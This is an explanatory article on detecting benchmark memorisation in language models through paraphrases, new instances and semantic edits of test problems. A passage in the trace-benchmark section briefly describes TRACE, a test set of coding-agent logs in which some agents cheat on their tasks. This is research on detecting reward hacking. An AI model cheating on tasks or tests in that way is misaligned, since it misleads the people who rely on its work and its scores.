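# Testing whether language models generalise or memorise by rewriting, varying and reusing benchmark problems

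## Why rewrite a test to look for memorisation?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and code. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers usually take a high score to mean that the model can solve problems of that kind. But a model may also score highly because the problems or their solutions were in the text it learned from.

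One way to tell generalisation from memorisation is to change the problems. A researcher takes an original item, called the base sample or seed, and makes variants of it by a stated change, such as different wording, different numbers or a different requirement. The variants of one base sample form a family. A model that can solve that kind of problem should do about as well on the family as on the base sample, while a model that relies on having been trained on the base sample should do worse on at least some of the variants. Programming problems suit this method well because a computer can check the answers.

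### Scoring a program by running it

A typical programming item gives the model a function name and a short description of what the function must do. The function the model writes is called the generated solution. The benchmark includes a reference solution, which is known to be correct, and unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct function must return.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark of this form, called HumanEval, to measure Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from the hosting site GitHub. HumanEval has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They ran the programs instead of comparing their text with the reference solution because many different programs do the same job. When they measured textual overlap, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They wrote all the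 problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single generated solution. Chen and colleagues define it as a case of a more general score, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. For each problem they draw n solutions, count the c that pass every test, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

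where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k solutions picked at random from the n all fail. With k = 1 it equals (n − c)/n, so the score for the problem is simply c/n: a problem on which 50 of 200 solutions pass contributes 0.25. Averaging over all problems gives the benchmark score.

A program can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. According to *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), a stronger set of tests for the same HumanEval problems lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3%. Even perfect tests would show only that a program works, not whether the model had memorised it.

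OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence that models had memorised parts of the benchmark, which consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects for which the model must write the fix. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description never explicitly calls for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the project in question, had perhaps gained such a parameter around version 4.1, which was information from outside the task. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for leaked tasks. All three reproduced reference fixes or details of the task text for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

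### Memorisation, generalisation and contamination

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines good generalisation as the successful transfer of knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. By this definition, a model generalises on a kind of problem if it solves items of that kind that it has not seen. It has memorised an item if its success depends on having seen that item and does not carry over to new items that require the same skill. Because both definitions depend on how the model performs on new items, its score on items it has already seen cannot show whether it has generalised or memorised.

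Contamination, by contrast, is the presence of test items, or equivalent material, in a model's training data. Such material can enter through public code repositories, for example. Contamination is a fact about the data and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

Contamination may not lead to memorisation, and even when it does, the model's score may not rise. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, an early and small language model, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled test items, then compared how it did on those items and on similar ones it had not seen. In one run, on film reviews, BERT was about 15 points better at filling in the labels of the reviews it had seen. After the usual further training for the task, its advantage on those reviews was less than one point.

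Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, produced a similar split in Pythia, a family of small research models, by putting ten copies of each leaked school-maths problem into the training data. When training adjusted only about 0.2% of the largest model's parameters, for three passes over the data, its answers to the leaked problems still varied from one sample to the next. When training adjusted all the parameters, with identical contamination, the model began repeating the training answer. Sela uses "memorised" only for near-verbatim repetition, though, and the probabilities that the lightly trained model assigned to the leaked text still revealed the leak more often than not.

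Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured how much exposure changes a score. Each problem had four options, and the right one depended only on a private fact that could not be worked out from the problem. Two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, were trained on the relevant facts, with every record repeated 32 times. Accuracy rose from the chance level of about 25% to between 28% and 36%. Singh applied the newly trained weights at less than half strength, so the size of this gain is a poor guide to ordinary training. Still, a model can be trained dozens of times on the fact it needs and get most of the questions wrong.

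The cleanest test of memorisation would compare two models that differ only in whether one item was in their training data. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) count an item as memorised if the model trained on it reproduces it and the other model does not. Training a second large model for every item costs far too much, so they use earlier checkpoints of the same model as an approximation. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually have no access to earlier checkpoints and cannot remove an item from the training data, but they can change the item itself.

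### Codex and the altered HackerRank problems

*Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues, 2022) tested Codex on 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a competitive programming site, by submitting its programs to the site's own tests. Codex solved 111 from the problem description alone and all 115 in a more generous set-up.

Then they altered the problems. One problem was to find the sum of the elements in a set, and Codex solved it. When they changed "sum" to "product", Codex still returned the program for the sum. They found 20 problems that allowed a similarly simple change, and Codex failed on 17 of the variants, often by returning the solution to the original. Multiplying the elements of a set is no harder than adding them, so a difference in difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

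They also deleted the input and output formats from 100 problems, and Codex still wrote programs that fitted the deleted formats in 84 cases. When they kept only the first sentence of 88 problems where that sentence gives no goal, Codex produced complete working solutions to 33. For example, given only that a Dr. John Wesley has a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names, Codex wrote the program that the full problem called for, which computes the average mark.

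These deletion tests seem weaker evidence of memorisation than the altered problems. Problems on one site tend to share input conventions, which a model could learn without storing any single problem. A model could also reasonably guess that someone with a column of marks wants the average. Lucky guessing is a less plausible explanation for 33 complete solutions, and even less plausible when a model asked for a product gives a sum.

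The result of 17 failures out of 20 applies to Codex, a model several generations behind those in use in 2026. Twenty problems is also a small sample, and Karmakar and colleagues could not inspect the training data. The design has remained useful longer than the result. They also proposed problem templates with slots, which could turn one problem into up to 250 variants. In one template, the slot held the name of a logical operator. Codex wrote a correct program for XOR, the operator in the original problem, but failed on NAND.

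A second experiment from the same year separated two kinds of change. In *DS-1000*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) took 20 problems from a set of exercises for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Copies of the set appear thousands of times on GitHub. A later version of Codex scored 72.5% on the original problems. Its score fell to 50.8% when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the surrounding code without changing the reference solution, and to 23.6% when they changed the required result, such as from a maximum to a minimum.

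### Three relations between a problem and its variant

What a variant can reveal depends on how its correct answer relates to the base sample's. For example, a base sample might ask for a function that returns the sum of the numbers in a list that are greater than 10, and have a short reference solution.

```python
def total_large(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n > 10)
```

For the list `[4, 12, 10, 30]` it returns 42.

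A paraphrase changes a problem's wording but not the task or its correct answer, so the reference solution still applies. For example, a paraphrased problem might read, "Add up every entry that exceeds 10 and give back the result."

A new instance changes the values, so the same method still works but usually gives a different answer. In this example, the function might add up the numbers greater than 25.

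```python
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n > 25)
```

A semantic edit slightly changes what the problem requires, so that the original solution is wrong. For example, the edited problem might require a function that returns how many numbers are greater than 10.

```python
    return sum(1 for n in numbers if n > 10)
```

A memorising solver would store problem texts, each with its program, and return the program whose problem text looks most like the new one. A general solver would work out a program from the new problem's description.

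| Item | Correct result for `[4, 12, 10, 30]` | Memorising solver | General solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base sample | 42 | 42, passes | 42, passes |
| Paraphrase | 42 | 42 and passes, if the new wording still leads to the stored problem | 42, passes |
| New instance | 30 | 42, fails | 30, passes |
| Semantic edit | 2 | 42, fails | 2, passes |

A paraphrase therefore detects memorisation only when it depends on the exact wording. A new instance detects more, but a solver that had stored "sum of the numbers above some limit", with the limit left blank, would pass it and still fail the semantic edit. Whether such a solver has memorised a problem or learned a small method depends partly on how one defines memorisation. Real models are less consistent than either imaginary solver and tend to pass some variants in a family and fail others.

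It can also be hard to tell a new instance from a semantic edit. In a logic puzzle, the answer is separate from the method. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes changing one person's statement in a puzzle so that the solution is different but the same principle still solves it, at about the same difficulty. In a programming problem, the program is itself the answer, so changing a limit from 10 to 25 is enough to make the stored program wrong. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists a swapped constant as a change of logic. Whether the old method still works is a more useful criterion, and under it a problem with a new limit is a new instance.

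Each variant needs at least one test that the original solution fails. All three programs above return 0 for the list `[3, 7]`, so if that were the only test, the memorising solver would pass every variant.

### Why familiar code is not a fault

On the base sample, the memorising solver returned correct code it had seen before, as programmers often do. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) reports that copying files between open-source projects is common and that many developers are aware of it. One survey of 4.5 million GitHub projects, summarised in *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), found that 70% of the code consisted of clones of earlier files. There are decent reasons for reusing code, several of which appear in *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning* (2022). Completely new code may introduce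 subtle bugs, a familiar solution can be easier to read, and people often repeat a common solution from memory without noticing. Recall may also help a model fix a bug that duplicates one it has already seen, as Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues note in *Automated Program Repair* (2024).

Two programs can also look alike without copying. Almost every sensible way of writing `total_large` would look much like the one above. Meeus and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested OLMo-3-32B, a model with public training data, on functions from a collection of Python code. After training on the collection, the model completed 1.6% of the functions almost word for word. A checkpoint from before that stage of training already did so for 1.2%. Either the earlier training data contained nearly identical code or the functions were predictable, and the comparison does not show which.

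Similarity to the original solution starts to matter when the task has changed and the old code no longer solves it. Zhang and colleagues use the term "harmful memorisation" only when a model solves the original task but fails a rewritten one with code that still closely resembles the original solution. They don't claim that the original was in the training data, since a model could also fail this way by missing the one detail that changed.

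## What can rewording a problem or a reasoning trace reveal?

A model that solves a benchmark problem but fails a paraphrase of it may have memorised the original wording. It may instead have found the new wording harder to follow, or the paraphrase may have changed the task.

### How to make a paraphrase and check it

Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, because writing thousands by hand would take too long. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with MGSM, a set of 250 school-maths word problems in English and ten other languages.

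Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, reworded each problem. It had to copy every number and formula exactly, ask for the same final quantity, and neither add nor drop any facts, units or conditions. It also had to change the vocabulary and reorder the sentences while staying in the original language. A program then extracted the numbers from both versions and compared them. If they differed, Gemini received the same prompt again until they matched.

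The comparison ignores the order of the numbers, since the sentences may have moved, and it ignores the words around them. It therefore misses some changes of meaning. The earlier problem was to add up the numbers in a list that are greater than 10. "Add up every entry that exceeds 10" keeps that meaning and passes the check. "Add up every entry that is at least 10" also passes, because 10 is still the only number in it, but it changes the right result for the list `[4, 12, 10, 30]` from 42 to 52. A program that correctly solves this reworded problem would fail the original tests.

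As a further check, Liu and colleagues had Gemini solve both versions of each problem. It gave the same answer to both in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the language and the set of problems. This is reassuring, but Gemini wrote the paraphrases and may handle its own phrasing better than another model would.

When rewording multiple-choice questions, the answer options should stay in their original order so that only the question's wording changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a procedure that does this while producing five paraphrases of each question. The prompt for the rewriting model also includes an instruction to avoid negations, presumably because a misplaced "not" would reverse the question's meaning.

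### Reworded maths problems with and without written reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models could sometimes answer correctly without writing any reasoning, and the researchers wanted to know whether they were recalling the answers. For each model, they kept only the problems it got right at least once in ten attempts when made to answer immediately. They then paraphrased each problem and, separately, made a new version with one number raised slightly, usually by 1 or 2.

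The results for English were as follows. Each figure counts a problem if any of ten attempts gave the answer in question.

| Model size | Paraphrase solved, no reasoning | Paraphrase solved, with reasoning | Old answer to new instance, no reasoning | Old answer to new instance, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 70% | 100% | 31% | 25% |
| 14 billion | 86% | 100% | 27% | 16% |
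| 32 billion | 81% | 99% | 32% | 20% |

When the models could write out their reasoning, rewording the English problems made almost no difference. Results were worse in some other languages. Even with reasoning, the smallest model solved only 35% of the Swahili paraphrases, while the largest solved 92%. The smallest model's low score probably reflects weak Swahili more than memorisation.

Without reasoning, scores fell from 100% on the original problems to between 70% and 86%, but the 100% comes from the way Liu and colleagues chose the problems, so part of the fall could occur without any rewording. If a model gets a certain problem right one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten new attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even with the wording unchanged. A second run on the unchanged problems would show how much of the fall comes from this selection.

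The new instances give somewhat better evidence of recall. Without reasoning, the models gave the original problem's answer to about 30% of them. Liu and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on memorisation, since about 10% of the changes to the numbers left the right answer the same. A model making a rough guess could also give the original answer by chance, because adding 1 or 2 to one number often changes the result only a little. The rate fell when the models wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly worked them out.

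### Reworded science questions

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found a clearer fall. The test used 599 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a harder part, and two small models from 2024, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged. A program rejected any rewrite that was empty, identical to the original or much shorter, and used the original question if three retries also failed.

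Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points when the questions were reworded. Mistral's fell the most, from 84% to 74% on the easy questions, a net loss of about 30 questions out of 300. Qwen's fell from 90% to 84% on the same questions. In some cases, a model got only the reworded version right.

These drops are hard to interpret. The automatic checks did not test whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and Navarro Carranza found on reading them that some had gained or lost information. The study also did not check whether the models' training data contained ARC questions. Finally, the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, the condition in which Liu and colleagues' models also did worse on paraphrases.

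Other paraphrases of multiple-choice questions have had much smaller effects. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports scores for nine models under two paraphrasing strategies. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, the best model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 56.7% to 55.5% under one strategy and 54.3% under the other. On BBQ, which tests for social bias, it lost at most about a point. No other model lost as much as two points on either benchmark, and several gained slightly. However, most of the other models scored close to chance on MMLU, so their scores had little room to fall.

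### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases in coding prompts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, made 12,834 variants of the HumanEval problems by changing function names, variable names, examples and descriptions. Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, attempted each variant ten times. The table gives pass@1, in percent, for three kinds of change to the description: typos, dictionary synonyms and paraphrases by GPT-4o.

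| Model | Original | Typos | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 68.0 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 54.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 22.0 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| CodeGen 7B | 21.8 | 18.7 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| InCoder 7B | 7.9 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Paraphrasing lowered scores by between 1.5 and 8 points, far less than the 22 points that Codex lost on the NumPy exercises when Lai and colleagues changed their wording or surrounding code. Some of the loss may come from faulty variants. GPT-4o was told to keep the meaning, but testing followed rewriting without a check in between. The dictionary synonyms could also be odd. When the same method changed function names, `string_sequence` became `string_episode`.

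Several changes raised scores. Adding typos to variable names raised DeepSeek's score from 68.0% to 68.9%. When GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions to fit the function signatures and examples better, CodeLlama rose from 22.0% to 41.7%, while DeepSeek lost about 8 points. Memorisation of the original text cannot explain a gain on text the model has not seen. A simpler explanation is that models find some wordings easier than others, and which wordings are easier depends on the model.

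Wang and colleagues also measured how much each variant's score changed, whether up or down. For DeepSeek, a paraphrase changed the success rate on a problem by 16.7 points on average, about twice the overall fall. They take these changes as a sign that rewording affects the models, but chance accounts for part of them. If a model solves a problem half the time, two batches of ten attempts at the same prompt will differ by about 18 points on average.

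Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026), in *Code Roulette*, measured how much generated code changes when the prompt does. They gave four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) coding tasks with growing numbers of typos, synonyms or paraphrased passages. They then compared the structure of the resulting programs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. Typos changed the programs much more than synonyms or paraphrases did. Once typos affected about 60% of the characters, similarity to the original programs had dropped to about 0.3, but by then the prompts were barely readable.

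The most useful part for detecting memorisation compares sets of tasks. One set had 20 old problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, which were very probably in the models' training data. Another had 20 LeetCode problems from March 2025, after the training data ended. The programs changed less for the old problems than for the new ones. Paleyes and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise a familiar problem from weak signals and return much the same code even when the prompt is badly garbled.

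If they are right, memorisation can make a model less sensitive to rewording, as it did for the imaginary memorising solver that passed the paraphrase. The evidence is only suggestive, because each set had only 20 problems, the old and new problems may differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test whether the programs were correct. The programs varied most on 22 tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, but those tasks were open-ended, and even repeated runs of the same prompt gave programs with a similarity of only 0.7.

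### When the new wording is simply harder

Zhu and colleagues (2023) proposed Clean-Eval, which rewords the items of a benchmark that may have leaked into training data to try to measure a model's performance without the effect of contamination. They take a drop in scores as a sign that the rewording has removed this effect. In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) object that this neglects difficulty. A harder wording lowers the score even of a model that has never seen the item, and this drop looks like evidence of contamination. An easier wording can raise scores enough to cancel out a real effect of contamination.

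They used addition to demonstrate the problem, since the task stays the same however the request is worded. They put each of 1,000 pairs of numbers into seven request templates written by GPT-4. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, did much better on the same sums with "Find the sum of" than with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

They then deliberately contaminated the model by training it on 700 of the pairs, each in one of the seven templates, and held back the other 300. For additions with 5, 6, 7 and 11 digits in total, the model scored higher on unseen pairs in some templates than on pairs it had trained on in others, so the wording could affect scores more than the contamination that the rewording was meant to expose.

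The same sensitivity appears even when models cannot have memorised the wording. *State of What Art?* (2024) tested older models on task instructions that people had reworded after the models' training, and scores still depended on which version a model received. Larger models also show some sensitivity to wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters scored differently on English and Spanish versions of the same questions, with gaps of 3.0 to 7.3 points on the harder part of ARC. The gaps shrank when the scoring used, for each answer option, whichever of several paraphrases the model gave the highest probability.

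A model scoring a few points lower on paraphrased problems is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. The evidence is stronger if the same kind of rewording doesn't lower its score on comparable problems that it cannot have seen.

### Rewording a reasoning trace

Some test items contain a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead from a problem to its answer. The tested model has to judge the trace, for instance by identifying the first wrong step. Other items contain the log of an AI agent, which records its reasoning and actions at each step. In these items, a researcher can reword the trace and leave the problem unchanged.

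A faithful rewrite of a reasoning trace keeps every fact, operation and intermediate value, and each step still uses the same earlier results. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, represent these dependencies as a graph, with a node for each calculation and an arrow from each result to the steps that use it. Two traces are equivalent if their graphs match, whatever their lengths.

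In one of their examples, someone has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The answer is 18. Suppose a test item pairs this problem with a faulty reasoning trace, with step 2 labelled as the first wrong step.

| | Trace in the test item | Faithful rewrite | Unfaithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 + 8 = 14 | Buying 8 more takes him from 6 toys to 14. | Buying 8 more takes him from 6 toys to 14. |
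| Step 2 | 14 − 5 = 8 | He gives away 5 of the 14 and keeps 8. | He gives away 5 of the 14 and keeps 9. |
| Step 3 | 8 × 2 = 16 | Doubling the 8 gives him 16. | Doubling the 8 gives him 16. |
| First wrong step | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the unfaithful version, the rewriting model has corrected the subtraction in step 2. Step 3 is now wrong because it should double 9. If step 2 is still labelled as the error, a judge that correctly picks step 3 is marked wrong. All three traces end in 16, so comparing final answers would not reveal the change, but comparing the numbers step by step would.

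An agent's log may contain no numbers to compare. Xu and Gao (2026) show a log in *Auditing Failure Attribution* from a text game in which the agent says it is ready to place a book, although it has not found one. A rewrite such as "once I have the book, I can place it" would sound similar but remove the error.

Rewording a reasoning step can also reveal whether it is labelled correct or incorrect. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) concerns models that grade reasoning step by step. Its prompt for rewriting formal reasoning steps in natural English requires the writer to preserve all truth values and propositions. For text that a grading model will read, the prompt also forbids words such as "mistake", "invalid" and "unsupported", because a grader could learn to look for those words instead of checking the step.

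Automatic checks on reworded traces are less dependable than the number check on questions. Wang and Reid used a statistical classifier based partly on the graphs, and a language model as judge. The classifier tended to reject wordy rewrites, while the judge tended to accept them. On one set of school-maths rewrites, the classifier passed 28.8% of the concise versions but only 12.9% of the wordy ones. The judge agreed with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, in 88.3% of cases, so more than a tenth of the labels were disputed.

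### Test sets built from traces

Researchers mostly expand test sets for finding wrong steps by changing what a reasoning trace claims. *PRMBench* (2025) starts from correct solutions and has a model introduce errors of a given type, such as a redundant step. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserts a single fault into a correct run of a simulated support desk and compares each faulty log with the original.

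Comparing a judge's results on faulty and clean logs shows whether it is detecting the faults. In one set-up, a judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories, but it flagged clean runs just as often, because these faults left the reply unchanged and the judge's input was therefore the same in both cases. When told to check every step, the same model caught all the faults in these categories and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

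TRACE, the test set in Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, has 517 logs of coding agents, some of which cheat on their tasks. A model generated each log separately, and software engineers reviewed them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is closer to trace paraphrasing. It pairs rewordings that should leave a judge's score unchanged with edits that should reverse it. However, it rewords judged responses in general and does not keep a trace's steps fixed.

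None of these test sets isolates the effect of rewording a trace, and no test set seems to have grown mainly by rewording traces.

### How far does the wording of a trace matter?

Xu and Gao isolated it in a separate experiment. They asked models to find the faulty step in logs from the Who&When Pro benchmark, each of which contains one deliberately inserted error. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of 311 logs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. For 285 of the logs, another model then reworded the reasoning at the faulty step without seeing the label or the rest of the log. As a control, it also reworded the step before. People reviewed 60 pairs of original and reworded text and judged 56 equivalent and four slightly different.

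Rewording the faulty step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, before the benchmark, so it cannot have memorised these labelled logs. For GPT-4.1, at least, the result measures only sensitivity to wording.

The rewrites may also have been too mild. Xu and Gao had trained a simple classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time. It identified the faulty step in every original log and in 273 of the 285 reworded ones. The inserted errors evidently had a recognisable vocabulary, much of which survived the paraphrasing.

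Xu and Gao also trained two small models on the benchmark's own labels. These scored almost 100%, and rewording the faulty step did not lower their scores. But the models had learned a shortcut based on where the agent's written reasoning stops. In these logs it stops right after the error, a side effect of how the benchmark's makers inserted the error. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, the two models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. Paraphrasing had left the shortcut in place, so the models' steady scores did not show that they could find errors.

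Wang and Reid studied traces as an aid to solving problems. They rewrote a model's own trace in a concise and a wordy version, masked the numbers, and had the model complete the answer from each. The wordy version usually helped by 1 to 4 points as scored by a language-model judge, though many of the differences could be due to chance. Some differences were much larger. OLMo-2-7B gained 27.6 points from the wordy version on a puzzle about joining letters, while a Qwen model lost 20.6 on a coin-flipping puzzle.

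In a second experiment, Wang and Reid started from correct solutions and replaced one right step with a wrong one. Accuracy on school-maths problems fell by 5 to 7 points for the Qwen models and by up to 20 for some others. For the stronger models, a wrong step affected accuracy more than writing style did. Weaker models were more sensitive to style, and Mistral-7B gained 33 points from a wordy version of the correct solution. But the experiment did not filter out rewrites that weren't equivalent to the originals, so the wordy versions may have contained extra reasoning.

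Wang and Reid also compared shorter and longer traces that models had written while following the same plan, so no rewriting was needed. Among 13 independently trained reasoning models, accuracy on competition maths was only 0.5 points lower with the longer traces.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial maths problems whose every step a program can check. Before training, they scrambled words in the reasoning traces, which left none of the damaged traces a valid derivation. Scrambling the words in the first 10% of each trace's sentences barely changed accuracy compared with clean traces, even on problems harder than those in training. Scrambling 30% lowered accuracy on the hardest training-level problems from 98.8% to 74.9%, still well above the 24.7% reached by a model trained without any traces.

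Traces from unrelated problems did not help in this way. A model trained on them answered 82% of ordinary problems correctly, while the model without traces answered 88%. On harder problems, the model trained on unrelated traces did little better than a program that always answers zero. So the content of a trace can matter a great deal for harder problems, although a model can learn from text that no reader could follow.

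These models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than models in general use, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. Even the model trained only on valid traces gave invalid ones for 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems. In about half of those invalid traces, the arithmetic was correct and the only error was using the wrong quantities. Checking the final answer would miss such errors, so anyone checking a reworded trace has to compare each step with the problem.

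## How are new instances of a problem made, and how are their answers known to be right?

A new instance of a problem usually needs a new answer, whereas a paraphrase keeps the original one. If the new answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and its lower score can be mistaken for a sign of memorisation. Experts can write and check new problems by hand, but at competition level this is too expensive to repeat whenever a benchmark leaks. A language model can supply answers cheaply, but it is least reliable on hard problems, which benchmarks for strong models need.

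Researchers mostly use a program that computes the answer from the values in the problem. If the program is right, it can correctly answer any number of new instances.

### Templates written by people

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) wrote code that makes new instances of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. For each problem, one function picks values, another puts them into the text and a third computes the answer.

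One of the problems is to find the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not adjacent after its letters are shuffled. The E's can occupy 21 different pairs of positions, 6 of them adjacent, so the answer is 15/21, or 5/7. For a word of n letters with exactly two E's, the same reasoning gives (n − 2)/n. The answer function therefore takes only the word's length as input, and returns 4/5 for a ten-letter word.

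They converted 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems this way, choosing those that at least one of their models could solve. Some problems could not be varied because they were already in general form or made sense with only one set of values. They also found mistakes in MATH. For the equation √(3x + 6) = x + 2, the official answer is 1, although −2 is also a solution.

Hand-written functions can contain mistakes too. In one published example, the text describes a spinner with four equal sections, but the function that picks the values can give it more than four labels. The answer function counts all the labels, so some instances contradict themselves.

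Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) guarded against such slips in *GSM-Symbolic* with several checks. They wrote 100 templates from GSM8K, a popular set of school-maths word problems, and set conditions on the values, such as divisibility where the answer must be a whole number. A program confirmed that the original values met these conditions and gave the original answer. They then read ten random instances of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two of the tested models got right. *LPDS* (2026) reuses the templates and describes extending their lists of names and objects by hand.

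*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar benchmark, RV-Bench, built from MATH and LeetCode problems. One original problem is to find the probability that two dice add up to 4. The template allows two, three or four dice and any total they can reach, and a program counts the outcomes. For three dice and a total of 9, it counts 25 favourable outcomes out of 216.

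A new instance can have a correct answer and still differ in difficulty from the original. The original dice problem has 3 favourable outcomes, but a version with four dice and a total of 14 has 146, which are far more work to list. Hong and colleagues limited the ranges of values for this reason, but a limit that keeps difficulty similar for one solution method may not do so for another.

This work takes skilled labour. Hong and colleagues chose six graduate students by an entrance exam and got 230 usable templates from a sample of 500 problems. The students also checked each other's work. Having GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 draft some of the code saved about 15 minutes per problem, but the researchers did not trust models to do the whole job.

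### Specifications written by a model

By 2026, models were also writing the templates. *EternalMath* (2026) prompts a model to turn material from a mathematics paper into a problem template with an executable solution. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, version dated November 2026) applies the idea to existing benchmarks. GPT-5 reads an original problem and writes a "specification", which consists of a text template, a generator that picks valid values, and a program that computes the answer.

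Their simplest example starts from a problem in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, so that 3 remain. The template replaces the names and numbers with slots. The generator picks two different names and two whole numbers, n apples at the start and k given away, such that 0 < k < n < 100. The answer program checks these conditions again and returns n − k. In Python, the two programs might look like this:

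```python
def generate(rng):
    n = rng.randint(2, 99)
    k = rng.randint(1, n - 1)
    giver, receiver = rng.sample(NAMES, 2)
    return n, k, giver, receiver

def answer(n, k, giver, receiver):
    valid = 0 < k < n < 100 and giver != receiver
    return valid, n - k
```

Two draws by hand give two new instances.

| | Values | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | n = 5, k = 2 | Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain? | 5 − 2 = 3 |
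| First draw | n = 41, k = 17 | Maya has 41 apples and gives 17 to Tom. How many remain? | 41 − 17 = 24 |
| Second draw | n = 88, k = 9 | Omar has 88 apples and gives 9 to Lena. How many remain? | 88 − 9 = 79 |

If a faulty generator picked n = 6 and k = 6, the answer program would mark the draw as invalid and the pipeline would discard it.

VeRA can also make hardened variants, which change the meaning of the original problem in ways intended to make it harder. In the apple example, the giver then buys m more apples, so the answer becomes n − k + m, which is 54 when n = 41, k = 17 and m = 30. The old program would return 24, so GPT-5 has to write a new one.

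The method is the same for a problem from AIME, an American high-school competition. A triangle has incentre I (the centre of its inscribed circle) and circumcentre O (the centre of the circle through its corners), and the line IA is perpendicular to OI. The problem gives the radius of the outer circle, R = 13, and of the inner circle, r = 6, and asks for AB · AC. The answer program uses three steps:

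OI² = R(R − 2r)

IA² = R² − OI² = 2Rr

AB · AC = IA² + 4Rr = 6Rr

The original values give 468, and a variant in Spanish with R = 89 and r = 22 gives 11,748. The generator must only use values that a triangle can have, which in this problem means R must be larger than 2r. Without that condition, the formula would return 360 for R = 10 and r = 6, although no such triangle exists.

### How VeRA checks its programs

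GPT-5 has up to 20 attempts to write a specification for each original problem. The pipeline runs the code on sample values under time and memory limits, and sends GPT-5 a description of any failure.

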